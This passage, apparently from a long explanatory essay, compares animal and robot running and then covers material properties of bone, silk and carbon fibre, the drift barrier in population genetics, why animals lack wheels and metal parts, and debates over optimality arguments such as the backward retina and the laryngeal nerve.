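To test whether the remaining differences could explain why animals run better than robots, they imagined a runner that combined the best parts of both, with fat for fuel, carbon-fibre bones and muscles controlled by a huge neural network. They suspected that roboticists still couldn't make it run as nimbly or reliably as an animal, even in a simulation where the frame never broke and the controller had complete information about its surroundings. They concluded, by elimination, that animals run better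 because their parts work together better.

They give four reasons why integration is hard. Engineers lack good measures of agility and robustness, which makes both hard to optimize. Parts interfere with one another, as when a stronger motor makes a leg heavier. Combinations can behave in ways that nobody could predict from the parts. There are also far too many possible combinations to try them all.

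The argument is plausible, but nobody ran the imagined experiment. Elimination also works only if the list of measures is complete, and the comparison left out some, such as how well materials resist cracks and how easily muscle fits into awkward spaces. In a commentary, *Why can animals outrun robots?* (Burden, 2024), the review's lead author accepts that the review may have focused on the wrong measures. He also notes an exception to its conclusion. A runner that could never refuel would go much further on fat than on petrol or batteries, so in that case the energy store does explain the whole runner's performance.

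### Races in 2025 and 2026

Burden and colleagues wrote in 2024 that animals were faster than robots of every size. The first Beijing half marathon for humanoid robots, in April 2025, did little to change this. Only six of the 21 robots finished (Mukherjee, 2026, *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*). The winner took 2 hours 40 minutes and needed three battery changes (Stuff, 2025).

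A year later, a robot built by the phone maker Honor finished the Beijing half-marathon in 50 minutes 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human record. Live Science's *Humanoid robots have outpaced human runners in the half-marathon* (2026) attributes the robot's endurance partly to pumps that circulate water around its joint motors. The robot steered itself, as did about 40% of the entrants, but Mint's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, posts time faster than human world record* (2026) also reports that one robot fell and another hit a barrier. In August 2026 a humanoid ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, compared with Usain Bolt's 9.58 (Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?*).

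People are slow for their size, however. Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics*, cite a formula for the top speed of mammals, in kilometres per hour, where $m$ is mass in kilograms:

$$v=25.5\,m^{0.26}\left(1-e^{-22m^{-0.6}}\right).$$

The formula gives a 90 kg mammal a top speed of 63 km/h, or 17.6 metres per second, while Bolt reached little more than 12. Tao and colleagues' four-legged robot, BP2, weighs 36 kg and ran at 10.74 metres per second outdoors, about 65% of the 16.6 that the formula gives for its mass. It started slowly and took 12.2 seconds to run 100 metres. On a treadmill, it stayed above 10 metres per second for 86 seconds while its hottest joint warmed by nearly 2 °C every second.

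BP2 is some of the best evidence for the integration argument. Robot designers usually make legs as light as possible, but Tao and colleagues calculated that heavier legs can help at high speed. When one leg swings, it pushes on the body, which pushes on the other legs. With the right timing and distribution of mass, these pushes supply part of the torque each motor would otherwise have to provide. BP2's hind legs drew roughly the same peak power as the motors of HOUND, an earlier robot that reached only 6.5 metres per second. BP2 was 65% faster at similar motor power, which suggests that earlier robots used their motors poorly, although the two robots differ in other ways and some of the researchers work for the company that makes BP2.

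None of these races tested rough ground or recovery from injury. Krywko reports in *Watch a robot dog run a marathon faster than the average human* that RAIBO2 could not interpret its camera images, so a person steered it through the marathon by remote control. Katie Byl, an engineer quoted in the article, says the humanoids racing in China needed several battery changes from a support team.

### Bone, wood and silk beside steel and carbon fibre

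An animal's skeleton must be stiff enough not to bend too far and strong enough not to break. The table gives Burden's typical values, with textbook figures added for wood, nacre (mother-of-pearl) and spider silk. Strength per density measures how much load a given weight of material can carry.

| Material | Stiffness (GPa) | Strength (MPa) | Density (g/cm³) | Strength per density (kPa·m³/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
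| Bone | 19 | 165 | 1.95 | 85 |
| Tendon | 1.5 | 100 | 1.15 | 87 |
| Softwood, along the grain | about 10 | about 90 | about 0.5 | about 180 |
| Nacre | about 70 | about 100 | about 2.7 | about 37 |
| Spider dragline silk | about 10 | about 1,100 | about 1.3 | about 850 |
| Aluminium | 75 | 302 | 2.7 | 112 |
| Stainless steel | 195 | 1,350 | 7.85 | 172 |
| Carbon fibre in resin | 110 | 800 | 1.55 | 516 |
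| Kevlar, an aramid | 76 | 1,240 | 1.38 | 899 |

Carbon fibre is about six times as strong as bone for its weight. Burden and colleagues rank steel last by this measure in their main text, but in their own data it is well above both bone and aluminium.

Wood does better than its modest strength suggests. A tall, thin column usually fails by buckling, or bending sideways under load, before the material breaks. The load at which it buckles is proportional to its stiffness $E$ times the square of its cross-section. For a given height and load, the lightest solid column is therefore the one whose material has the highest

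$$\frac{\sqrt{E}}{\rho}.$$

Softwood scores 6.3 in the table's units, steel 1.8 and carbon fibre 6.8. A wooden column can therefore weigh less than a third as much as a steel one and nearly as little as a carbon-fibre one, which helps explain how trees grow so tall.

Tendon works as a spring. A springy material can store up to $\sigma^2/(2E\rho)$ of energy per kilogram, where $\sigma$ is now its strength. This comes to about 2,900 joules for tendon, 1,900 for carbon fibre, 600 for steel and 7,300 for Kevlar.

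Biology does especially well at *toughness*, the energy needed to break something. Nacre is about 95% aragonite, a brittle mineral similar to chalk, but it takes around a thousand times as much energy to break as the mineral alone. Its tiny mineral plates are layered with thin films of protein, and a crack has to wind around the plates and drag them apart. Bone also combines a brittle mineral with a flexible protein. Steel still resists cracks better than either, so the achievement is in making such tough materials from weak ingredients.

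Spider silk is tougher than aramid fibre but not as strong. It stretches by roughly a quarter before it breaks and absorbs about 160 megajoules per cubic metre, compared with about 50 for aramid. A bare aramid fibre is about three times as strong as silk; the table's lower figure for Kevlar is typical of fibres set in resin. Burden and colleagues leave silk out of their comparison because no animal uses it in its legs.

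Living materials can also repair themselves. Unlike a cracked carbon-fibre strut, a broken leg bone can heal on its own while the animal goes on living. But most proteins lose their shape well below the boiling point of water, while steel stays strong at several hundred degrees. Body fluids conduct electricity tens of millions of times less well than copper, which is too poorly for anything like an electric motor's windings. Explaining why animals don't make metal parts or wheels requires looking at how they grow and how selection works.

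### Scores for parts and for whole runners

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| **Parts** | |
| Power per kilogram, complete joint | roughly level |
| Peak torque per kilogram | roughly level |
| Efficiency of muscle and bare motor | motor ahead by about 3 |
| Movement from a kilogram of fuel or battery | fat level with petrol, ahead of batteries by about 10 |
| Strength per density, bone and carbon fibre | carbon fibre ahead by 6 |
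| Toughness, silk and aramid fibre | silk ahead by 3 |
| **Whole runners** | |
| 100 metres and half marathon, against people | robots ahead by 10 to 14% |
| Top speed outdoors, against mammals of 36 kg | mammals ahead by about 1.5 |
| Energy per kilogram and kilometre | depends on where the count starts |
| Rough ground, injury and repair | animals well ahead, with no agreed measure |

Nearly all these scores compare biology with engineered machines, and the benchmark for running has changed a lot since 2024. Only muscle's efficiency has a clear physical limit, since no muscle can do more work than the free energy in its ATP. Measured against that limit, the headroom is a factor of about 5 for the mouse muscle and about 2 for the tortoise muscle.

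## When selection reaches a limit and what growth rules out

A biological design can fall short of a physical limit for two reasons. Natural selection may stop improving it before it reaches the best design a growing body can build, or that best design may itself fall short of the limit. Neither affects the F1 motor much, at least in the work it gets from each ATP. Legs seem to be limited more by what a body can grow than by where selection stops, since no animal can grow carbon fibre or copper windings.

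### What selection needs

Selection works best on a trait when organisms with better versions of it leave more offspring over many generations. For an animal that hunts at night, detecting more photons is useful every night of its life, as it was for its ancestors. Selection does much less when an advantage is temporary. A mutation that raises the number of offspring by 1% in wet years and lowers it by 1% in dry years has no lasting advantage if wet and dry years are equally common.

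Selection can also approach a limit more easily if the gain depends mainly on one quantity, such as the number of photons detected, because any mutation that raises this quantity is then an improvement. Agility is harder to improve because it depends on how muscles, bones and nerves work together.

Selection has to reach a better design through small steps, each of which must be useful or at least harmless. A thousandfold improvement takes about 700 successive gains of 1%. Selection can't favor a worse design now because it would lead to a better one later. An insect with some of its facets merged into one crude lens would probably see worse than its rivals, even if its distant descendants might have had camera eyes.

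Conflicting demands make useful mutations rarer. In 1930 the geneticist Ronald Fisher pictured an organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each trait, and a mutation as a jump in a random direction. If a mutation can affect 25 traits, a jump a fifth as long as the distance to the best point lands closer to that point about 31% of the time. If it can affect 400, the chance is about 2%, because almost every jump disturbs something that already worked. The chance also falls as the organism approaches the best point, since a jump of the same length is more likely to overshoot.

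Finally, selection needs many generations and a large population. Both provide more mutations to choose from, and a large population also makes selection more sensitive to small advantages.

### The drift barrier

A helpful mutation can disappear by chance, for example if its first carrier dies in an accident or the carrier's offspring all inherit the other copy of the gene. *Genetic drift* is the random change in how common a gene variant is, and it is stronger in small populations. The *effective population size*, $N_e$, is the size of an idealised population with the same amount of drift as the real one. It is often much smaller than the actual population, and the usual estimate for humans is about 10,000.

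Most animals carry two copies of each gene, so a new mutation starts as one copy among $2N_e$. If it has no effect on survival or reproduction, every copy is equally likely to become the ancestor of all later ones, and the mutation has a $1/(2N_e)$ chance of taking over. If one copy raises its carrier's expected number of offspring by a small fraction $s$, standard theory gives the chance as

$$P=\frac{2s}{1-e^{-4N_es}}.$$

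Dividing this by $1/(2N_e)$ shows how much the advantage helps:

$$\frac{P}{1/(2N_e)}=\frac{x}{1-e^{-x}},\qquad\text{where}\qquad x=4N_es.$$

The same formula covers harmful mutations, for which $s$ is negative.

| Size of $s$, as a multiple of $1/(2N_e)$ | Chance of spreading if helpful, relative to no effect | Chance of spreading if harmful, relative to no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
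| 0.1 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.00000004 |

When $s$ is well below $1/(2N_e)$, helpful and harmful mutations spread about equally often. Harmful ones arise more often, because there are more ways to damage a working part than to improve it, so the trait gets worse as fast as selection can improve it. This limit is called the *drift barrier*. Lynch (2012), in *The Population-genetic Environment*, applied it to mutation rates and also put it at $1/(2N_e)$.

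Population sizes from *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* (Liu and Zhang, 2021) show how much the barrier differs between species. Bacteria carry one copy of each gene, so their barrier is $1/N_e$. The last column of the table is for a mutation that adds one extra offspring per million.

| Species | $N_e$ | Drift barrier | Chance of spreading, relative to no effect |
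|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | $4\times10^8$ | $2.5\times10^{-9}$ | 800 |
| Mouse | $10^5$ | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 1.2 |
| Human | $10^4$ | $5\times10^{-5}$ | 1.02 |

Selection strongly favours this mutation in the bacterium and hardly affects it in the mammals, and the waiting times differ just as much. Suppose the mutation is a change to a single DNA letter, which occurs about $2\times10^{-10}$ times per generation in *E. coli* and $1.2\times10^{-8}$ times in humans. The bacteria would wait about 6 million generations for a copy that goes on to spread. At one division a day, that is about 17,000 years, and the mutation would need roughly 100,000 years more to take over. The human population would wait about 80 million generations, or 2 billion years.

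Not all microbes have such large effective populations, though. *Genome reduction occurred in early Prochlorococcus* concludes that the ancestors of an ocean bacterium that is now extremely common had an unusually low $N_e$.

### Evidence from mutation rates

Lynch's main evidence for the drift barrier comes from mutation rates, which biologists can measure in almost any species. Most mutations that affect survival or reproduction are harmful, so a gene variant that makes DNA copying more accurate gives its carriers healthier descendants. In a species that reproduces without sex, Lafond, Saravanakumar and colleagues, in *Reproductive mode and the evolution of mutation rate*, give the variant's advantage as

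$$s\approx\text{harmful mutations avoided per generation}.$$

In a species with sex, the advantage is about seven times smaller, because the variant soon separates from the DNA it protected. In either case, the advantage shrinks as copying improves. In the species without sex, halving a rate of 0.001 harmful mutations per generation gives an advantage of 0.0005, but halving a rate of 0.000001 gives only a thousandth of that. If nothing else opposes it, selection should lower the rate until the advantage of the next improvement falls below the drift barrier. Species with larger effective populations should therefore have lower rates.

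Species with larger effective populations usually have lower mutation rates. Lafond and colleagues give a rate of $1.2\times10^{-8}$ per DNA letter per generation for humans and $7.6\times10^{-12}$, about 1,600 times lower, for *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled pond organism. Lynch, Ali and colleagues report in *The divergence of mutation rates and spectra across the Tree of Life* that rates fall as effective population size rises within every major group of organisms. Sung, Ackerman and colleagues (2016), in *Evolution of the Insertion-Deletion Mutation Rate Across the Tree of Life*, found a similar pattern in 14 species for mutations that add or remove DNA letters.

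A comparison of two yeasts is a better test, because it doesn't involve population size. Budding yeast usually carries two copies of each chromosome and fission yeast usually carries one. Selection should have improved DNA copying most in each yeast's usual state, since the yeast spends most generations in that state. Lafond and colleagues report that each yeast does have a lower mutation rate in its usual state. Lynch, Ackerman and colleagues (2016) argue that the drift barrier also explains why cells have some very inaccurate copying enzymes. If a cell rarely uses an enzyme, a more accurate version would prevent few mutations.

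The correlation between mutation rate and population size may have another cause, since animals with small populations also tend to live longer and reproduce later. Lafond and colleagues describe a 2026 analysis by Weinstein and Roy, who found that generation time affected both population size and mutation rate, while population size had no separate effect. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* (de Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues, 2026) reports that mutation rates per generation vary only about tenfold across animals, although generation times vary a thousandfold. The theory may still account for this, because a gene variant that causes extra mutations every year does more harm in a long-lived animal, which could offset the stronger drift in a small population.

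Liu and Zhang raised a more direct objection. They removed a DNA repair gene from budding yeast to speed up mutation, then grew 96 lines for about 1,500 generations each, repeatedly cutting every line back to a single cell so that selection could hardly act. They then put the gene back and measured the lines' mutation rates. If yeast had been at the drift barrier, nearly all large changes should have raised the rate. Of the 32 lines whose rates changed significantly, 19 had higher rates than the original strain and 13 had lower ones. Ten of those 13 had rates at least 50% lower. Deleting a single gene, PSP2, cut the rate by 42%.

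The variance in mutation rate among natural yeast strains was also at least 540 times smaller than it would be without selection on the rate. Selection seems to oppose lower rates as well as higher ones, perhaps because accurate copying takes time and energy. Liu and Zhang estimate that the mutation rate is over 3,000 times the drift barrier in yeast, about 2,000 times in *E. coli* and 19 times in humans. Unlike the yeast experiment, these ratios depend on uncertain estimates of the barrier.

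This shows that a trait may stop improving well before it reaches the barrier, but it doesn't change the calculation of the smallest advantage that selection can use. Genome size is another difficult case. Drift should allow useless DNA to build up in small populations, but Roddy, Alvarez-Ponce and Roy (2021), in *Mammals with Small Populations Do Not Exhibit Larger Genomes*, found no such pattern among mammals.

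### Why good enough can be stable

Selection on a trait weakens once something else limits survival. Enzymes show this clearly, because a cell makes most substances in a series of steps. Let $x$ be an enzyme's total activity, meaning the amount of enzyme times its catalytic efficiency. The flow of material through the whole pathway, called the *flux*, is roughly

$$J=J_{\max}\frac{x}{K+x},$$

where $K$ is the activity that gives half the maximum flux. When $x$ is small, doubling it nearly doubles the flux. When $x$ is much larger than $K$, the other enzymes limit the flux and extra activity makes little difference. A small fractional improvement $\delta$ in the enzyme raises the flux by a fraction

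$$\frac{\Delta J}{J}\approx\delta\,\frac{K}{K+x}.$$

A 1% improvement therefore raises the flux by 0.5% when $x=K$, but by only 0.01% when $x$ is about 100 times $K$.

*Protein Homeostasis Imposes a Barrier on Functional Integration of Horizontally Transferred Genes* fitted a curve of this kind to data from *E. coli* with different versions of DHFR, an enzyme that cells need to make DNA. Bacteria with less DHFR activity than normal grew more slowly, but those with more didn't necessarily grow faster.

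Another *E. coli* enzyme, IMDH, helps make the amino acid leucine. *Pervasive Cryptic Epistasis in Molecular Evolution* measured how its activity affects the bacteria's fitness, and fitted a curve in which $K$ is 0.00032 of normal activity. According to this curve, a cell with 1% of the normal activity loses about 3% of its fitness, and one with half the normal activity loses about 0.03%. A perfect enzyme would raise fitness by only about 0.03%.

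On that curve, making IMDH 1% better raises fitness by about $3\times10^{-6}$. This is slightly below the drift barrier for a mouse but over 1,000 times the barrier for *E. coli*, so drift and diminishing returns can't explain why the bacterium's enzyme isn't better. The study suggests a further reason, which is that selection on the enzyme must be much weaker in nature, where leucine is plentiful, than in the experiment, where the bacteria had to make their own. Lynch's slides, hosted by ICTS, list the gap between enzymes and the diffusion limit among the effects of drift. Drift is a more plausible explanation for species with small populations than for bacteria, unless an enzyme's effect on fitness is extremely small.

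Diminishing returns could also explain why enzymes in central metabolism tend to be faster than others. *Modeling genome-wide enzyme evolution predicts strong epistasis underlying catalytic turnover rates* simulated the evolution of *E. coli*'s enzymes. Because a few reactions couldn't go any faster, speeding up the other enzymes brought almost no benefit, even though they could still improve. The enzyme that limits a pathway may also change over time. In the simulations in *Selection on metabolic pathway function in the presence of mutation-selection-drift balance*, no enzyme limited the pathway permanently.

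A mediocre enzyme can persist for a very long time. Mutations that make it worse reduce the flux and strengthen selection against further damage, while mutations that make it better leave selection too weak to preserve the gain. Competition can prevent this balance. A gazelle has to outrun the cheetahs living now, and as gazelles get faster, more of the food goes to the fastest cheetahs, so speed may remain valuable to both.

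### What growth rules out

An engineer can make parts in a furnace, assemble them while the machine is off and redesign the machine from scratch. An organism has to assemble itself at body temperature from elements in its food and surroundings, and stay alive while it grows. Its living parts need blood or some other supply, and muscles and sense organs usually need nerves too. Each of its ancestors had to work well enough to reproduce.

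The best-known example is the wheel. In *Why the Wheels Won't Go* (1983), the biologist Michael LaBarbera called the absence of wheeled animals part of his profession's folklore, as quoted in Improbable Research's *Again, Why Don’t Animals Have Wheels?* (2013). One explanation is that a freely turning wheel can't stay connected to the body, because any blood vessel or nerve crossing the axle would twist more with every turn. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made this argument, but Science Musings (1993) points out that engineers pass electricity and fluids into rotating parts through sliding contacts and seals. Such a connection is therefore physically possible, though it isn't clear how an animal could grow one.

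Bacteria avoid the problem by being small. A small molecule takes about

$$t\approx\frac{L^2}{6D}$$

to diffuse a distance $L$. With $D$ at 700 square micrometres per second, it crosses 1 micrometre in about a quarter of a millisecond, but takes more than six hours to travel 1 centimetre. A flagellar motor can get everything it needs by diffusion, whereas a living wheel as big as a coin would need its own blood supply. A wheel of dead material, like a hoof, would need no blood, but it couldn't repair itself.

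LaBarbera thought the main reason was that wheels are often a poor way for animals to travel. Consider a wheel of radius $r$ that carries a weight $W$ and meets a step of height $h$. The horizontal push on the axle needed to lift the wheel over the step is

$$F=W\,\frac{\sqrt{h(2r-h)}}{r-h}.$$

Pushing a wheel over a step a tenth as high as its radius takes a horizontal force of about half the weight on the wheel. A step half as high as the radius takes 1.7 times the weight, and no horizontal push is enough when the step is as high as the radius. A mouse-sized animal with wheels 1 centimetre in radius would struggle to cross pebbles that a bicycle rolls over easily. Bicycles and cars also depend on roads, which wild animals didn't have.

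LaBarbera argued that organisms evolved to use rotation wherever it is a practical way to travel. Science Musings' *The nature of the wheel is just not in our nature* gives the example of *Nannosquilla decemspinosa*, a small crustacean with legs too short for walking on land. When waves leave it on a beach in Panama, it travels by backward somersaults and rolls for nearly half of each one. The beach is hard and smooth, as LaBarbera's argument requires, but the animal turns its whole body and has no axle, so it fits Gould's argument equally well.

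Metals are a clearer example of what growth rules out. Iron isn't scarce in animals, and an adult human contains about four grams, mostly in blood. But smelters extract the metal by heating ore with carbon to more than 1,000 °C, which would destroy any living tissue. Chitons, a group of marine molluscs, instead harden their teeth with an iron oxide that they make at sea temperature. Making pure silicon also takes too much heat. Diatoms, which are microscopic algae, build glass shells from silicon and oxygen, but manufacturers grow the crystals for solar cells from liquid silicon at about 1,400 °C. Even if an animal could make a steel bone, the bone would have to carry the animal's weight while growing several times longer.

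High-temperature engines are impossible for the same reason. A heat engine takes in heat at temperature $T_h$ and releases some of it at a lower temperature $T_c$, both measured from absolute zero. Its efficiency can't exceed

$$\eta_{\max}=1-\frac{T_c}{T_h}.$$

A heat engine working between a body temperature of 310 kelvin and surroundings of 290 kelvin could turn at most about 6% of its heat into work. With gas at 2,000 kelvin, the limit is about 85%, although real engines fall well short. Muscle avoids this limit by using chemical energy directly instead of turning it into heat first. The mouse muscle's 21% efficiency is close to that of petrol engines, so animals lose little efficiency by not having hot engines.

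Growth also allows things that engineers can't yet match. The machinery that repairs a body can also build another one. *E. coli* can copy itself in about 20 minutes under good conditions. By Liu and Zhang's figures, a mutation changes a letter in the functional part of its DNA only about once in 1,200 generations. Cells build huge numbers of nearly identical proteins, with each atom in a particular place. This precision allows a machine as small as ATP synthase to work. We should expect organisms to compare well with engineered devices in tasks that depend on molecular precision.

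### A checklist

These conditions suggest six questions to ask about any trait, including learning:

1. Has one measurable quantity had a large effect on survival or reproduction for a long time?
2. Would a small improvement still increase the number of offspring, or does something else now set the limit?
3. Can the design improve in small steps that are each useful or harmless?
4. Can it improve without making other traits worse?
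5. Is each step worth more than the drift barrier, and have there been enough generations?
6. Could a living body grow the better design?

If the answer to the first five questions is yes, the trait should be near its constrained optimum. The sixth helps show whether that optimum can be near the physical limit. These questions came partly from the eye, the leaf and the other cases in earlier sections, so those cases aren't a fair test of them.

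The checklist predicts well how much β-galactosidase *E. coli* makes. The bacterium uses this enzyme to digest lactose, but making it takes resources away from growth. *Systems biology of lactic acid bacteria* describes how Erez Dekel and Uri Alon measured the enzyme's benefit and its burden, then grew bacteria at fixed lactose concentrations. The amount of enzyme directly affected growth, mutations could change that amount in small steps, and the populations were large. The checklist therefore predicts that the amount should settle near the level that best balances the enzyme's benefit against the resources it takes. It did so within 300 to 500 generations, and bacteria with more lactose made more enzyme. This is an easy test, though, because the conditions stayed constant and adjusting an amount is much simpler than evolving a new design.

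The checklist predicts *E. coli*'s mutation rate badly. Fewer errors should mean healthier descendants, and the bacterium has an enormous population and a very long history. In experiments in *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum*, bacteria without one of their DNA repair systems quickly evolved lower mutation rates by other means, so small steps towards better copying exist. Halving the normal rate should give a selective advantage of about 0.0004, about 160,000 times the drift barrier. The checklist therefore predicts a rate close to the barrier, but Liu and Zhang's estimate is about 2,000 times higher.

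The most likely explanation is that the answer to the fourth question is no. Accurate copying may slow growth, although Lafond and colleagues say that the only good evidence for this comes from viruses. A high mutation rate can also help bacteria adapt to new conditions. In one long experiment, three of twelve *E. coli* populations evolved mutation rates about 100 times higher than normal and then adapted faster than the populations that kept the original rate. But almost any trait might involve a hidden conflict, so it is too easy to propose one after a prediction fails. The fourth question is useful only if someone measures the conflicting demands before finding out how well the trait performs.

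## When optimality arguments in biology can be trusted

Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin criticized *adaptationism*, the practice of explaining traits as optimal or near-optimal products of natural selection. They thought evolutionary biologists were too quick to explain away traits that fell short of an expected optimum. A way of arguing that would make almost any organ look optimal provides very little evidence that an eye or a brain is optimal.

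### Gould and Lewontin's critique

*The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) begins with the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering spaces between the arches that hold up the dome. Any dome on rounded arches has such spaces, and the artists made use of them. Their mosaics fit so well that a visitor might think the builders made the spaces for the mosaics. The title also refers to Pangloss, the character in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes that noses exist to carry spectacles.

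Gould and Lewontin describe adaptationist work as having two steps. First, a biologist divides the organism into traits and explains each one as the best design for some function. If a trait seems poorly designed, the biologist then calls it a compromise that benefits the whole organism. The first step can go wrong because some traits aren't separate things. The human chin, for example, results from how two growing regions of the jaw interact. The second step is a bigger problem, because it lets biologists count every shortcoming as more evidence of good design.

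Gould and Lewontin also objected that when one evolutionary explanation failed, biologists proposed another. In 1976 David Barash placed a stuffed male near two bluebird nests while the resident male was away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The returning males attacked the model and their own mates the first time, and did so much less later. Barash reasoned that a rival is only a threat while he can still father the eggs. Gould and Lewontin suggested that the males had learned that the model was harmless, which Barash could have tested by showing it for the first time after laying. Other researchers repeated the study with a related species and found that males never attacked their mates. These researchers proposed that replacement mates were scarcer in the second species, and concluded that both results agreed with evolutionary theory.

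Gould and Lewontin accepted that selection is the most important cause of evolution, but they wanted explanations to be tested in ways that could prove them wrong. In *Optimization principles, revisited*, Bialek (2026) calls their argument "a caution not an objection" and points out that it contains no equations and almost no numbers. He thinks a claim of optimality should be about a hard problem. If a random design would do the job nearly as well as the best one, we learn little about selection from finding a design that performs well.

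### What a good fit can show

In 1990 the biologists Geoffrey Parker and John Maynard Smith defended optimality models as a way to test assumptions about an animal, rather than to prove that selection produces optimal animals. A modeller states what the animal gains, which options it has and what limits it, then calculates the best option. If the animal does something else, at least one of these assumptions needs changing.

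In the dung flies Parker studied, a male fertilises more eggs the longer he mates, but each extra minute adds less and delays his search for another female. Parker's model put the best duration at about 41 minutes, and real males stopped after about 36. The five-minute difference is a reason to look for an advantage or disadvantage that the model left out. This is a sensible way to study flies, but it assumes that the animal does the best it can, so it can't support an inference from flies to brains.

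Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, also wanted to test that assumption. They distinguish three claims about a trait: that selection played some role in it, that selection was an important cause, and that selection alone explains it, in which case the trait is the best of the available alternatives. Biologists often produce evidence for the second claim and conclude the third. To test the third, Orzack and Sober would build a model in which selection is the only force and compare its numerical prediction with data by ordinary statistical standards.

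They insisted on numbers because people judge the same data so differently by eye. One book described data on wasp sex ratios as meeting the predictions "with incredible precision", while another author saw "a great deal of scatter" in them.

The test also requires data on individuals. Suppose the best strategy is to choose between two behaviours at random, half the time each. If half the animals always do one and half always do the other, the population has the right average, but no animal follows the best strategy. Orzack and Sober found only two sets of studies with data that could distinguish these cases. In one of them, Jane Brockmann and colleagues followed female digger wasps in New Hampshire, which either dig a nest or enter one that another wasp has dug. A female makes about 12 such choices in her six-week life. The mix of choices matched the model, and individuals didn't differ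 significantly from one another. The same model failed for a population in Michigan. Even the New Hampshire result calls for caution, because a small sample can hide real differences between animals and so make their behaviour look optimal.

Brandon and Rausher (2017), in *Testing Adaptationism*, argue that Orzack and Sober's definition of adaptationism and their test of it are both seriously flawed. Potochnik, in *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World*, argues that biologists seldom intend the strong claim and often mean only that a model correctly describes the part selection played. Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, distinguishes a claim about how powerful selection is, a claim about which questions matter most in biology, and advice on how to do research. Looking for good design may be excellent research advice even if most traits are mediocre. Cannell's argument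 that the brain is probably near its limits depends on the claim about selection's power.

### The recurrent laryngeal nerve

The recurrent laryngeal nerve controls most of the muscles of the larynx, or voice box. Its fibres leave the brain inside a larger nerve, the vagus, run down the neck past the larynx, loop under a large artery near the heart and return to it. In a giraffe with a two-metre neck, they travel about four metres to reach an organ perhaps 30 centimetres from the brain. At 50 metres per second, a signal takes 80 milliseconds to arrive, instead of the 6 it would take by a direct route.

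The recurrent laryngeal nerve's route comes from fish, in which the matching nerve passes behind an artery on an almost straight path to the gills. As necks lengthened and the heart moved down into the chest, the artery pulled the nerve with it. Each small change in the neck needed only a slightly longer nerve. Moving the nerve to the other side of the artery would have required a new arrangement in the embryo, with no useful halfway stage.

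The vagus passes the windpipe and gullet and could supply both itself, so the detour isn't needed to reach them, although some people defend it because the nerve sends branches to both on its way. In fewer than 1% of people, an artery on the right side develops abnormally and the right nerve runs directly to the larynx. Their voices are usually normal, so a body can grow a shorter route that works.

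The nerve is good evidence that an inherited layout can persist for hundreds of millions of years after a better one becomes possible. It is weaker evidence about how much performance animals lose as a result, since nobody has shown that the signal delay does a giraffe much harm.

### The backward retina

In a vertebrate's eye, the light receptors (rods and cones) are at the back of the retina and point away from the light, which first has to cross several layers of nerve cells. The fibres that carry signals to the brain run over the front of the retina and leave through a hole, creating a blind spot. In humans, this spot is about 5.5 degrees wide, enough to hide ten full moons side by side. An octopus has a similar eye, but its receptors face the light and it has no blind spot. Many biologists have therefore called the vertebrate retina a blunder. The retina forms from a bulge of the embryonic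 brain that folds in on itself, which leaves the receptors facing backwards.

The defence rests mainly on Müller cells, long support cells that span most of the retina's thickness. In 2007 Kristian Franze, Andreas Reichenbach and colleagues held single Müller cells from guinea pigs between two laser beams and found that they guide light along their length, much like optical fibres. Light can therefore cross the nerve layers with less scattering. In 2014 Amichai Labin, Erez Ribak and colleagues reported that Müller cells in the guinea pig send green and red light to the cones and let more blue light leak out to the rods. This would improve daytime vision with little loss of night vision.

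These findings show that the backward layout does less damage than it seems to, but not that it is better than the alternative, because a retina with its receptors in front wouldn't need to guide light through nerve cells. Sorting colours could be a benefit, but light guides could also sit in front of forward-facing receptors. At the centre of the human retina, where vision is sharpest, the nerve cells lie to one side and leave a pit over the cones, which suggests that the layers do affect the image.

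A second defence is more promising. Rods and cones need a lot of energy and constantly replace the membranes that hold their pigment. Because they point backwards, their tips touch a dark layer of cells that recycles pigment and worn-out membrane, with a rich blood supply behind it. This layer would block the light if it were in front. Octopuses need it less because light itself can reset their pigment, so they are a less fair comparison than they first appear. Still, the recycling layer may be a good use of a layout that arose for another reason, like the mosaics in Venice.

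"Blunder" is therefore too strong a word for the retina's layout, but nobody has shown that the layout is optimal. The blind spot is a loss, though each eye sees what falls in the other's blind spot. Individual rods can still respond to single photons despite the layout.

### How a search for optimality can mislead

Every constraint in a model rules out some alternative designs. Suppose 1,000 possible designs would do better than the real one, and each new constraint rules out half of those that remain. After ten constraints, only about one better design is left, and the organism looks nearly optimal however good or bad it is. Researchers can avoid this by measuring each constraint independently instead of choosing it to make the model fit.

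Fly vision is an example of an optimality argument done well. Flies seem to judge motion by multiplying signals from neighbouring receptors, so doubling a scene's contrast quadruples the estimated speed. Dividing the rate at which brightness changes over time by how steeply it changes across space would give the true speed if the signals were perfect, but it magnifies errors, especially where brightness hardly varies across the scene. Multiplying can be more accurate there, despite its apparent flaw.

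That could be another excuse, since it depends on what flies usually see. So Rob de Ruyter van Steveninck and colleagues built a 187-pixel camera that copies a fly's view and carried it through woodland while sensors recorded how it turned. Bialek reports that the best estimate followed the multiplication rule for most of the data. Detailed comparisons with the fly's neurons are still under way. Bialek also reports that, for about the first 30 milliseconds of a response, the motion-sensitive neuron H1 comes within a factor of two of the best precision its receptors allow.

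Choosing the goal after seeing the data causes a similar error. Gould and Lewontin mention the zigzag edges of some clam shells, which biologists first explained as a way to strengthen the shell and later as a sieve. The later explanation may be right, but repeated attempts make a match more likely by chance. If a researcher compares an unoptimized trait with 20 unrelated goals, and accepts any match that chance would produce 5% of the time, the probability of at least one match is

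$$1-0.95^{20}\approx0.64.$$

A reader who hears only about the goal that matched can't know how many others failed.

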